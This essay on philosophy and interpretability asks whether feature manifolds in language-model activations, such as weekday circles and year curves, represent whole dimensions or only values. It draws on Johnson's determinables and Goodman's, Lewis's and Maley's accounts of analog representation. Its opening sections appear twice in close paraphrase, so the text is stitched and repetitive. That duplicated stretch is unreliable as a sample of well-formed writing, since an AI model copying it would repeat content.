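# Dimensions and values in neural networks: analog magnitude representation and the content of feature manifolds

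## The question: dimensions, values and activation vectors

A neural network such as a large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. The list at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) is called an activation vector. A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called activation space. For some families of inputs, these points lie roughly along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. For example, the points for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for the years of the twentieth century lie in order along a bending curve.

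We might say that the circle represents the day of the week and that a point on it represents Tuesday. The claim about the circle is harder to understand than the claim about the point, because the day of the week is the respect in which Tuesday differs from Wednesday, rather than another day. The question is whether a manifold can represent a whole dimension like this while its points represent values on it. The question is philosophical, but it also matters in practice, because researchers who try to interpret networks usually describe each neuron, or each other unit they find, separately. Those descriptions may leave out a dimension that many units cover together.

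### Determinables and determinates

Philosophers distinguish a dimension from its values with the terms "determinable" and "determinate", which the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson proposed in *Logic, Part I* (1921). A determinable is a general property, such as colour or shape, and its determinates are specific ways of having that property, such as red or circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* points out that the distinction is relative, since red is a determinate of colour but a determinable for scarlet. Similarly, position in the week is a determinable, the individual days are its determinates, and "early in the week" is at an intermediate level.

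Johnson compared two sentences that look alike, "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man". The second attributes to Plato a property, being human, that he shares with other members of the class. According to Johnson, red, green and yellow share no such further property that analysis could extract from them. He thought we group them because of the special way in which they differ from one another. Red differs in this way from blue but not from circular, which is merely something other than red.

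From this he drew several features of the relation. Determinates of one determinable exclude one another, so a surface that is red all over cannot also be blue, and a Tuesday cannot also be a Friday. Many determinates can also be ordered by similarity. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, and Johnson spoke of a "betweenness" that the properties themselves fix. The series may be continuous, with a further value between any two, or discrete, with a next value after each. It may also be cyclic, and it may have more than one dimension, as colour does with hue, brightness and saturation. The days of the week form a discrete, cyclic series, in which Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Friday and Sunday is next to Monday.

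Determinates also differ from species in the traditional sense. On the traditional account, a species is defined by adding a separate property to a broader kind, as *human* adds rationality to *animal*. Johnson calls such a property a "foreign" adjective. No such property is added to *colour* to get *red*, or to position in the week to get Tuesday. A determinable also does not seem to be a mere list of alternatives. In John Searle's example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry", but it is not a way of being yellow-or-angry as it is a way of being coloured. Some philosophers do hold that colour is just the disjunction of all the colours, and the dispute is open.

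None of the marks is quite universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a sauce that is both sweet and sour, a possible exception to exclusion, and asks whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon, a possible exception to order. But exclusion and order hold for weekdays, years and most other magnitudes found as manifolds, which is one reason the vocabulary fits them so well. The similarities between the properties in a determinable are analogous to the distances between the points in a manifold.

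In 1949, Arthur Prior rejected Johnson's view that determinates have only their manner of differing in common. He argued that red and blue also share the fact that both characterise a thing in respect of its colour. The same question applies to a network's activation vectors for the seven days of the week, which may have only their mutual distances in common or may also share a component that marks them all as days.

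### Vehicles, contents and the tools of interpretability

That last question is about the vectors themselves rather than what they represent. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. A line on a map is a vehicle, and the river it represents is its content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to researchers who study the inner workings of networks, because the field uses the word "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of both uses from two well-known papers. In one passage, features "are connected by weights", so they must be parts of the network. In another, a neuron responds to a feature such as a dog's snout, which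 is part of the world.

The ambiguity causes more confusion than usual with manifolds because both activation vectors and the things they represent have determinable properties. Lying somewhere on the circle is a determinable property of an activation vector, and lying at a particular angle is a determinate of it. Position in the week is a determinable property of days. It is therefore easy to mistake a discovery about the shape of the vehicle for a discovery about the generality of the content.

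In the standard account, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes each feature as having a vector, which gives its direction in activation space, and a feature activation, a single number for how strongly the feature is present in the input. Each direction is multiplied by its feature activation, and the results are added together. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks work this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found the phrase in two new papers from 2022 and in 447 from 2025, and they show that its meaning varies. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the circular representation of weekdays counts as evidence against it. In its weak form, it is that some features are directions, which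 hardly any finding could refute.

Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Their example is a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear classifiers trained on the network's activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99 per cent accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The activations did encode the board, but in different terms from those the experimenters first tried.

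A circle can be consistent with linearity if we separate two ideas that early statements of the hypothesis combined. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second claim was much deeper, and features that satisfy it can have two or more dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects: a displacement from one activation to another, a rule for decoding a property, a sum of directions, or a subspace. A circle of weekdays fits the subspace version because it needs a plane to contain it.

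Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding directions without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder returns an approximation

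$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i + b,$$

where each $w_i$ is a direction from a learned dictionary and $b$ is a constant. Each entry of the list, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. Training minimises the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on active latents, so the autoencoder has to explain each vector with few of them. The penalty has side effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the usual form of it also pushes down the strengths of the latents that stay active, and that later designs try to avoid this, some by simply fixing how many latents may be active at once. A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one size of dictionary gives the true list.

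A latent varies in only one number, its activation. Higher activation in a latent for a dog's snout makes sense as more evidence of a snout. It is much less clear how a latent should represent a property that is always present and varies only in the form it takes.

To visualize a manifold, researchers usually compute principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, and plot the points on the first two or three. Such a plot can make the data look simpler than they are. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted weekday activations that look like a neat ring in two components and found that the ring also varies along a third. Olah had warned that the variation that a clean projection leaves out may be essential to the geometry rather than noise.

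In steering, the experimenter changes an activation vector in the middle of a run and observes the effect on later layers or on the output. A probe is a simple model fitted to predict a property from activations. Lee and colleagues stress that steering is needed because a probe can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, both examined and steered the representation of time in Llama 2-7b, an open language model. He recorded the activations produced by the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and fitted a curve through half of them. Then, as the model completed prompts about release dates, he changed its activations by adding vectors that trace the curve, and could push the answer towards a year he chose. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language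 Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, report a similar effect when activations are moved along a circle.

### Three readings of a manifold

At one layer and one token, a network has one activation vector. Several manifolds may contribute to it, as when a text concerns a red car on a Tuesday, and the vector is then a sum of one point from each. The circle for days of the week, for example, is the range of points that could have been contributed. Researchers assemble it from many separate inputs, and the whole circle is never present in a single activation. This is a problem for treating the circle as a representational vehicle, because vehicles are supposed to have causal effects and the unoccupied parts of the circle have none on any given run.

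So there are three possibilities: a range of possible states can represent something, and position in the week is represented that way; the content of a single point includes the determinable; or position in the week is not part of what the network represents. The names used below for these positions are coined here, and some of the authors quoted under them might not accept the label.

On the *whole-dimension reading*, the manifold itself represents the determinable. Modell's definitions have this form. He defines a concept as a space of values, such as a line for time or a plane for location. A map that sends different values to different points in activation space represents the concept, and the manifold is the image of the whole space of values under a continuous map of this sort. So the map for time represents time in general, rather than a particular year such as 1975. *The Shape of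 Beliefs* (2026) similarly contrasts a "higher-level concept" such as the number system, which belongs to a whole manifold, with a lower-level one such as a single number. One can adopt such a definition without believing that the network has any content about time in general. To show that the reading is more than a convention, one would want evidence that later layers use the arrangement. For example, a single operation, such as a rotation through a fixed angle, might take every day to the next, or the network might behave sensibly at points that no ordinary input produces. Olah's example is midnight on Tuesday. If its activation lay between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

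A sceptic can correctly reply that a rotation still acts on one point at a time. I think the best defence of the whole-dimension reading is that the arrangement of the points explains why the same operation works for all seven days, even though no single run contains that arrangement. This leaves open whether explaining the success is enough to make the arrangement a representation, a question that also arises for much simpler devices than language models.

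## The question: dimensions, values and activation vectors

A neural network such as a large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers that transform them. The list that the network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) is called an activation vector. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. For some families of inputs, these points form orderly shapes. The points for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for the years of the twentieth century lie in order along a curve. A curve or surface of this kind is called a feature manifold.

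One might say that the circle represents the day of the week and that a point on it represents Tuesday. The claim about the circle is harder to understand than the claim about the point, because "day of the week" is the respect in which Tuesday differs from Wednesday, rather than a particular day. Can a manifold represent a whole dimension while its points represent values on it? This question is philosophical, but it also has a practical side. Researchers who try to interpret networks usually describe each neuron or other unit separately, and those descriptions may leave out a dimension that many units cover together.

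### Determinables and determinates

In *Logic, Part I* (1921), the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson gave philosophers terms for the difference between a dimension and its values. He called general properties such as colour and shape "determinables", and specific ways of having them, such as red and circular, "determinates". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* notes that the distinction is relative, since red is a determinate of colour but a determinable for scarlet. Position in the week is a determinable with Monday, Tuesday and the other days as determinates, and "early in the week" is more specific than position in the week but less specific than Monday.

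Johnson began with two sentences that look alike, "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man". The second attributes a property to Plato, being human, which he shares with other members of the class. Johnson denied that the first attributes a shared property to red in the same way. In his view, red, green and yellow have no further property in common that analysis could extract from them. We group them together because of the special way in which they differ from one another. Red differs in this way from blue but not from circular, which is merely something else.

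From this he drew several features of the relation. Determinates of one determinable exclude one another, so a surface that is red all over is not also blue, and a Tuesday is not also a Friday. Many of them can also be ordered by similarity. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, and Johnson spoke of a "betweenness" that the properties themselves determine. The series may be continuous, with a further value between any two, or discrete, with a next value after each. It may also be cyclic, and it may have more than one dimension, as colour does. The days of the week form a discrete, cyclic series, in which Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Friday, and Sunday is next to Monday.

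Determinates also differ from species in the traditional sense, which are defined by adding an outside property to a broader kind, as *human* adds rationality to *animal*. No such property turns *colour* into *red*, or position in the week into Tuesday. Johnson calls an adjective that adds an outside property "foreign". A determinable seems to be more than a list of alternatives, too. In John Searle's example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry", but it is a way of being coloured and not a way of being yellow-or-angry. Some philosophers, however, hold that colour is just the disjunction of all the colours, and the dispute is open.

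None of these marks holds in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a sauce that is both sweet and sour, so exclusion can fail. It also raises the question of whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon, so the order can be unclear. Exclusion and order both hold for weekdays and years, which is one reason the vocabulary suits manifolds. A manifold is a set of points with distances between them, much as a determinable is a family of properties with similarities between them.

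In 1949, Arthur Prior rejected Johnson's view that determinates have in common only the way they differ from one another. He argued that red and blue also have in common that they both characterise a thing in respect of its colour. Similarly, one can ask whether a network's activation vectors for the seven days of the week are related only by their distances from one another, or also share a component that marks them all as days.

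### Vehicles, contents and the tools of interpretability

That question concerns the vectors and leaves open what they represent. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. If a line on a map represents a river, the line is the vehicle and the river is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to researchers who study the inner workings of networks, because these researchers use the word "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two well-known papers. One describes features as parts of the network that "are connected by weights", while another describes a neuron responding to a feature of the world, such as a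 dog's snout.

The ambiguity causes more confusion than usual with manifolds, because both the vehicle (the activation vector) and the content (what it represents) involve determinables. Lying somewhere on the circle is a determinable property of an activation vector, and lying at a particular angle is a determinate of it. Position in the week is a determinable property of days. One can therefore easily mistake a discovery about the shape of the vehicle for one about the generality of the content.

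In the standard picture, vectors carry content additively. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes each feature as having its own vector, which gives a direction in activation space, and a feature activation, a number for how strongly the feature is present in the input. The activation vector is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks work this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found the phrase in two new papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025, and they show that its meaning varies. In the strong form, every feature that a network uses is a direction, so the circular representation of weekdays counts as evidence against it. In the weak form, only some features need to be directions, which hardly any finding could refute.

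Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear classifiers using the network's activations distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. The activations did encode the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

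A circle can be consistent with linearity if we separate two ideas that early statements combined. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second claim was much more fundamental, and a feature with two or more dimensions can satisfy it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects: a displacement from one activation to another, a rule for decoding a property, a sum of directions, or a subspace. A circle of weekdays belongs with the subspaces because it needs at least two dimensions.

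Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding directions without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns a vector $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder returns an approximation

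$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i + b,$$

where each $w_i$ is a direction from a learned dictionary and $b$ is a constant. Each entry of the list, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. Training minimises the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on active latents, so the autoencoder has to account for each vector with few of them. The penalty has side effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that a common form of it also pushes down the strengths of the latents that stay active, and later designs try to avoid this, some by simply fixing how many latents may be active at once. A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, an effect that researchers call feature splitting. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one true list for the right dictionary to find.

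A latent's strength is a single number. A latent for a dog's snout can be more or less active, which makes sense as more or less evidence of a snout. It is much less clear how a latent should represent a property that every date has, but whose value varies from date to date.

Researchers usually visualize a manifold by computing principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, and plotting the points on the first two or three. Such a plot can make the manifold look simpler than it is. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted weekday activations that look like a ring in two components and found that the ring also varies along a third. Olah had warned that the variation left over after a clean projection may be essential to the geometry rather than noise.

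In steering, the experimenter changes an activation vector in the middle of a run and observes the effect on later layers or on the output. Experimenters do this because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a probe (a simple model fitted to predict a property from activations) can show that the information is there but not that the network uses it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used both methods to study time. Modell took the activations that Llama 2-7b, an open language model, produced for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and fitted a curve through half of them. When the model completed prompts about release dates, Modell could push its answer towards a chosen year by adding to its activations vectors that trace the curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally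 Linear*, report a similar effect for movement along circles.

### Three readings of a manifold

At one layer and one token, a network has one activation vector. Several manifolds may contribute to it, as when a text concerns a red car on a Tuesday, and the vector is then a sum of one point from each. The circle for days of the week, for example, contributes only the point for Tuesday. The whole circle is the range of points that could have been contributed, which researchers assemble from many separate inputs, and it is never present in a single activation. A representational vehicle should have causal effects, and on any given run the unoccupied parts of the circle have none.

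So if the network represents position in the week, either a range of possible states can represent something, or the content of a single point includes that determinable. The network may also not represent position in the week at all. The names used below for these views are coined here, and the writers quoted under them might not accept the labels.

On the *whole-dimension reading*, the manifold itself represents the determinable. Modell's definitions have this form. A concept is a space of values, such as a line for time or a plane for location. A map that sends different values to different points in activation space represents the concept, and when the map is continuous, the manifold is the image of the whole space. The map therefore represents time rather than a particular value such as 1975. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "higher-level concept" such as the number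 system, which goes with a whole manifold, from a lower-level one such as a single number. One can adopt a definition like this without believing that the network has any content about time in general. The reading would be more than a convention if later layers turned out to use the arrangement. For example, a single operation, such as a rotation through a fixed angle, might take every day to the next, or the network might behave sensibly at points that no ordinary input produces. Olah's example is midnight on Tuesday. If its activation lay between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

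A sceptic can correctly reply that a rotation still acts on one point at a time. Probably the best answer is that the arrangement of the points explains why the same operation works for all seven days, even though no single run contains the arrangement. Whether explaining this amounts to representing something is a further question, which also arises for much simpler devices than language models.

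The *two-part reading* puts both contents into the momentary state. An activation represents the determinable by lying on the manifold, and the determinate by where on it it lies. Modell and colleagues come close to this when they write an activation as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x),$$

where the number $\rho_f(x)$ gives the presence of feature $f$ in the input $x$ and the unit vector $v_f(x)$ varies with its value. If an input involves colour, $\rho$ for colour is above zero, and $v$ depends on the precise hue, saturation and lightness. The evidence to look for is separate control. One intervention should change which day the network is dealing with while leaving it dealing with a day, another should remove the day altogether, and some later component should respond to the presence of a day whichever day it is.

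This reading does not follow from the fact that every Tuesday has a position in the week, because a representation of Tuesday need not represent everything that being a Tuesday entails. Similarly, a detector that responds only to scarlet treats green things and transparent things alike, and there is little reason to credit it with a representation of colour. Geometry alone does not settle the matter either. Modell's probe determines the position of the curve only up to a shift, and the method sets the curve's average to zero by convention. Every title in the data has a release date, so if the activations share a component that means "this has a date", the convention moves that component out of the curve and into the remainder. Judging by the curve alone would therefore decide the old dispute against Prior's side by convention.

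On the *point-by-point reading*, only individual points have content, and the manifold is merely the set of them. Olah gives a precise version, in which scaling any point on a manifold up and down produces a ray with a fixed meaning, in effect an ordinary one-dimensional feature for a single value. A manifold is then something like an infinite, continuous collection of such features. He adds that none of the rays is privileged, which makes the collection rather unwieldy for time or colour. The days of the week need only seven rays, so the reading is harder to dismiss there. It would gain support if later layers detected each day through its own direction and made no use of the spacing between days. An experimenter could then shuffle the days around the circle and adjust those directions to match without impairing the model's performance. The reading would also gain support if the points between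 the days turned out to have no function.

Much of the published evidence fits all three. Modell and colleagues measured how well the order of years along a curve in GPT-2 small, an older language model, matches the calendar, and found a rank correlation of 0.97 on one standard measure and over 0.99 on another. But a set of separate points can also be in the right order. Under all three, steering to the place for 1975 should also produce "1975". The informative experiments separate the arrangement from the individual points, or the presence of a dimension from the value on it.

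### Some weekday or other

If a letter says that a committee always meets on the same day of the week, the reader knows that the day is fixed but not which day it is. A state with this content represents a determinable (day of the week) but no determinate (Tuesday, for example). It would be the clearest case of a network representing a dimension as such, but none of the three readings guarantees that networks have states like this.

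Things in the world have specific properties. A coloured object has some specific colour, and the committee meets on some specific day. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this principle requisite determination, and Johnson thought it a universally adopted postulate that things are absolutely determinate, however loosely we characterise them. The content of a representation can be less specific. The philosopher Evan Fales observed that an imagined speckled hen may have no definite number of spots. But vehicles, which carry the content, are things in the world, so an activation vector on the weekday circle is at a specific angle. If the angle represents the day, a vector on the circle cannot leave the day unspecified.

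An unspecified day would therefore need a place off the circle. The centre is the obvious candidate because it is about equally far from all seven days, but it may already mean that no day is in question. It would mean this if features grow stronger by scaling, as Olah proposes, since moving inwards from Tuesday would then mean less and less of Tuesday. "No day" and "some day" would then share the same point unless a further component separated them. The two-part reading suggests looking for such a component, one that marks a day as present without giving it a position. The formula of Modell and colleagues does not allow for one, because they assume that whenever a feature is present in an input, the input has a value for it. That assumption is reasonable for their examples, colour names and dates of the year, but it would fail for the committee.

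Johnson supplies the beginnings of a test. From "greater than 7" one may infer "greater than 5" but not "divisible by 4", since 12 and 9 are both greater than 7 but only 12 is divisible by 4. From "twelve" both follow. Similarly, a network that represents a committee meeting as falling on some day of the week, without specifying which, should infer that a meeting two weeks later falls on the same day, but not that the day after the meeting is a Wednesday. Equal probabilities for all seven days in its output would not be enough to show that it represents the day this way, because a network that weakly represents each specific day would produce the same probabilities. Each of those seven representations would also support the two-week inference. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to remove whatever distinguishes the seven days from one another in the activations and check whether the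 network still makes the inference.

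## Thermometers and clocks: what makes a representation analog

A liquid thermometer shows one temperature at a time by the height of its column, and the other possible heights have no effect at that moment. Similarly, a network's activations contain only one point of a manifold at a time. The thermometer is easier to understand because people designed it and nobody disputes what its readings represent. Philosophers have long used thermometers and clocks to explain the difference between analog and digital representation, and much of what they say about a reading and its scale also applies to a point and its manifold.

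Suppose a thermometer covers 0 to 100 °C and its column rises in steps of 1 mm per degree. The column stays at 21 mm from 21 °C until the temperature reaches 22 °C, then jumps to 22 mm. A digital thermometer shows "21" over the same interval. Both have 101 possible readings and give the same amount of information. Most people would still call the column analog and the display digital, just as they would call a watch analog even if its second hand ticked through 60 separate positions.

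### Steps and continuity

A common view is that analog representations vary smoothly and digital ones vary in steps. Nelson Goodman developed a related but more precise view in *Languages of Art* (1968), and David Lewis restated it for the representation of numbers in *Analog and Digital* (1971). A scheme is dense if another mark could always fall between two different marks, and another number between the numbers they represent. A scheme is differentiated if one could in theory determine exactly which mark one has and which number it represents. Goodman counted dense schemes as analog and differentiated ones as digital. In *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2022), Lee, Myers and Rabin group John Haugeland's 1981 account with these views.

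A column that moves smoothly is dense because there is always another height between any two heights, but the stepped column has no reading between 21 mm and 22 mm. The stepped column is therefore digital by Goodman's test, like the numeral display and the watch with the ticking hand.

Lewis thought engineers' usage counted against this. Some analog computers receive a number as the setting of a variable resistor, so 137 ohms represents 137. The resistor may have a contact that slides along a wire, or a switch that brings a whole number of 1-ohm resistors into the circuit. Lewis did not know which kind engineers used, and he thought the computer was analog either way.

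Lewis also imagined a device that multiplies by weight. To multiply 3 by 17, one puts 3 grams of fluid in a timing vessel and 17 grams in a control vessel. The timing vessel drains at a constant rate. The weight in the control vessel governs the valve of a large reservoir, so fluid leaves the reservoir at 17 times that rate. When the timing vessel is empty, the reservoir has released 51 grams, the product. The fluid can be water or 1-gram metal pellets. The pellets make the representation differentiated, but the machine multiplies in the same way, and he saw no reason to call it digital.

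The philosopher Corey Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, concluded that the distinction between analog and digital is separate from the one between continuous and discrete. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, supported this with examples of historical analog computers that were discrete. Defenders of the older view that analog means continuous reply that it fits the theory of computation and much engineering practice, and that some other fields use the word "analog" in a different sense.

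That part of the dispute may be verbal, but density also doesn't explain how a scale works. Lee, Myers and Rabin imagine a map that uses infinitely many shades of red for infinitely many population densities, with the shades assigned at random. One shade might stand for 670 people per square kilometre, a very slightly different shade for 11, and a shade between them for 927. The scheme is dense, but anyone who misjudged a shade even slightly could be badly wrong about the population density. If darker shades stood for denser populations, a small error about the shade would lead to only a small error about the population density. This order makes the map usable, and a map with only a hundred shades can have it too. If analog representation required density, no arrangement of the weekdays could qualify, because there are only seven of them.

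### More represents more

Lewis limited analog representation to physical magnitudes that are "primitive or almost primitive". These are roughly the ones, such as mass and resistance, that a good formulation of physics would take as basic or could define very simply. He added this restriction because digital computers also represent numbers by physical magnitudes. In his example, the signs of 36 voltages in a circuit spell out a binary numeral, and the number it denotes is itself a physical magnitude of the circuit, which one can define from the voltages with some arithmetic. A length rounded to the nearest millimetre is still simple enough to qualify, so an analog magnitude can vary in steps. Digital representation combines several magnitudes that have few values each. For example, each wheel of a car's odometer has ten positions, and wheels at 2 and 1 represent $10 \times 2 + 1 = 21$.

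Maley kept the magnitudes but replaced the appeal to physics with a condition on how they vary. According to Maley (2023), in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, a representation is analog if the amount of some property of it specifies a quantity, and that amount is a monotonic function of the quantity. In the simplest case, this means that the amount never falls as the quantity rises. Amounts that differ by at least the resolution of the device must also represent quantities in the matching order. For the stepped thermometer, let $h(t)$ be the height in millimetres at temperature $t$, so that $h(t)$ is $t$ rounded down to a whole number:

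$$h(21.2) = 21, \qquad h(21.9) = 21, \qquad h(22.1) = 22.$$

If $h(t_1) < h(t_2)$, then $t_1 < t_2$, so a taller column always means a higher temperature. The converse fails because 21.2 °C and 21.9 °C produce the same height. With a resolution of 1 mm, the thermometer is analog by Maley's definition but not by Goodman's. The numeral display does not satisfy Maley's definition, because "22" has to look different from "21" but need not be larger or taller.

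In a later paper, *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley words the condition on resolution differently, saying that a change in the quantity shows up only if it is larger than the resolution. The stepped column is a minor counterexample, because a rise of only 0.2 degrees, from 21.9 °C to 22.1 °C, takes it up a step. A rise of a full degree always shows up, while a smaller one may or may not.

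It is also unclear exactly what a column at 21 mm represents. Lee, Myers and Rabin start from isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations. Maley objects that 101 heights cannot correspond one to one with infinitely many temperatures, and prefers homomorphism, which allows many temperatures to share one height. He also considers letting the height represent the whole band from 21 °C up to 22 °C as a single content. On that view, even an ordinary reading represents something slightly determinable, since the band is less specific than 21.4 °C. But a band one degree wide is still a value on the scale, and is much more specific than temperature as such.

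A homomorphism alone doesn't make a representation analog, because one is easy to find. Suppose 12 cm represents 0 °C, 44 cm represents 1 °C and 5 cm represents 2 °C. If we invent an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the mapping preserves order. Maley excludes such cases by requiring the mapping to preserve the order that the magnitudes already have, from less to more. The same caution applies to activation vectors, because if we can choose any relation among them, we can find one that matches the order of the years.

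### A hand that goes round

The watch is harder to fit to Maley's definition. Its second hand moves 6 degrees per second, so its angle reaches 354 degrees after 59 seconds and drops to 0 a second later, even though more time has passed. Maley uses clock hands as an example of an angle that increases with elapsed time, and this is true within one minute, or if we add up all the turning since the watch started. But the hand's position does not record how many turns it has made.

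Clocks deal with this by adding hands. The minute hand counts the turns of the second hand, and the hour hand counts those of the minute hand. If all three hands move in steps, the clock has $12 \times 60 \times 60 = 43{,}200$ readings, each a combination of three positions. An odometer works in a similar way, so such a clock may be closer to Lewis's definition of digital representation than it looks.

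On its own, the second hand represents a place in the minute, and no place in a cycle is greater than another. Lee, Myers and Rabin make the same point about hue. A photograph uses hues to represent hues and seems clearly analog, although green is not a greater or lesser hue than red. They conclude that analog representation does not require magnitudes and can use other relations instead. For the second hand, the number of degrees clockwise from one position to another corresponds to the number of seconds between them in the cycle. The hand travels 120 degrees from the 50-second mark to the 10-second mark, which represents 20 seconds.

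Maley could answer that an arc of 120 degrees is a magnitude even though the positions at its ends are not, since he counts distances and directions as magnitudes when he discusses maps. So "more represents more" still holds for arcs, up to one full turn, but a single reading gives only one of the two positions an arc lies between.

The relations also determine less about which value each position represents on a dial than on a straight scale. There is only one way to assign 101 bands of temperature to 101 heights so that taller always means warmer. But there are 60 ways to assign the seconds to the positions of a clock hand so that clockwise arcs match intervals of time, since we can start anywhere on the dial. Something else has to determine which position is zero, such as a mark at the top of the dial. Likewise, there would be seven ways to arrange the weekdays on a circle if we knew only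 which day followed which.

Some neurons in the visual system represent angles differently. As Maley describes them, each cell fires fastest when a stimulus is at its preferred angle, and more slowly as the stimulus rotates away in either direction. A 10-degree rotation to the left lowers the rate as much as one to the right, so the rate alone isn't enough to determine the angle. Telling left from right requires at least one other cell with a different preferred angle.

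### The rule behind a reading

Maley's definition concerns which heights go with which temperatures. Lee, Myers and Rabin argue that how this pairing comes about also matters. In their view, whether a representation is analog depends on the system's interpretation function, which assigns contents to vehicles, and not on the vehicles or the contents alone. A spy tapping Morse code on a desk and a geologist tapping out the pattern of a seismic wave may make identical sounds, but the spy's taps represent symbolically and the geologist's analogically.

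Lee, Myers and Rabin's main argument uses a thermometer with 100 possible heights. On an ordinary thermometer, the rule is that taller represents warmer. Someone could instead assign a temperature to each height separately and at random, and by luck give every height the same temperature it has on the ordinary thermometer. Lee, Myers and Rabin hold that only the ordinary thermometer is analog, because the random assignment makes no use of the order of the heights. They call the relations that a rule does use "rulebound". According to their rulebound structure theory, analog systems have rules that map relations among vehicles to relations among contents.

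They also allow for degrees, measured by mirroring, mass and purity. Mirroring is the largest share of the system for which the mapping is an isomorphism. If we swapped the meanings of the two tallest heights out of 100, we could restore the order by leaving out one height and one temperature, so mirroring would be 0.99. Mass is the number of vehicles that the rulebound relations tell apart. Purity compares mass with the number of differences that have to be stipulated. Suppose the column also comes in three colours, for clear, partly cloudy and overcast skies. With 100 heights and 3 colours, it has 300 possible states and a purity of $100/(100+3)$, or about 0.97. Height represents temperature analogically in this device, while colour represents cloud symbolically. A single vehicle can therefore be analog in one respect and not in another, as an activation vector might be.

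The lucky thermometer example is convincing only if there is a fact about which rule a system uses. For an instrument, the maker's procedure determines the rule. Nobody wrote the rule for a trained network, and Lee, Myers and Rabin deliberately leave open what rules are. But they note that it is easy to change one content without changing the others when someone has assigned them one by one, and hard when a single rule assigns them all. Researchers can test for this difference even in a system that nobody designed.

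Whether a representation is analog or symbolic may depend on the size of the scale. Lee, Myers and Rabin discuss trail signs on which a long, a medium and a short arrow represent three ranges of distance. Longer arrows represent greater distances, but a walker would probably learn the system from a key that lists each arrow separately. For this reason, Lee, Myers and Rabin expect small systems to be symbolic. The days of the week would need only seven separate assignments. A scale of years would need many more, so a common rule is more useful there.

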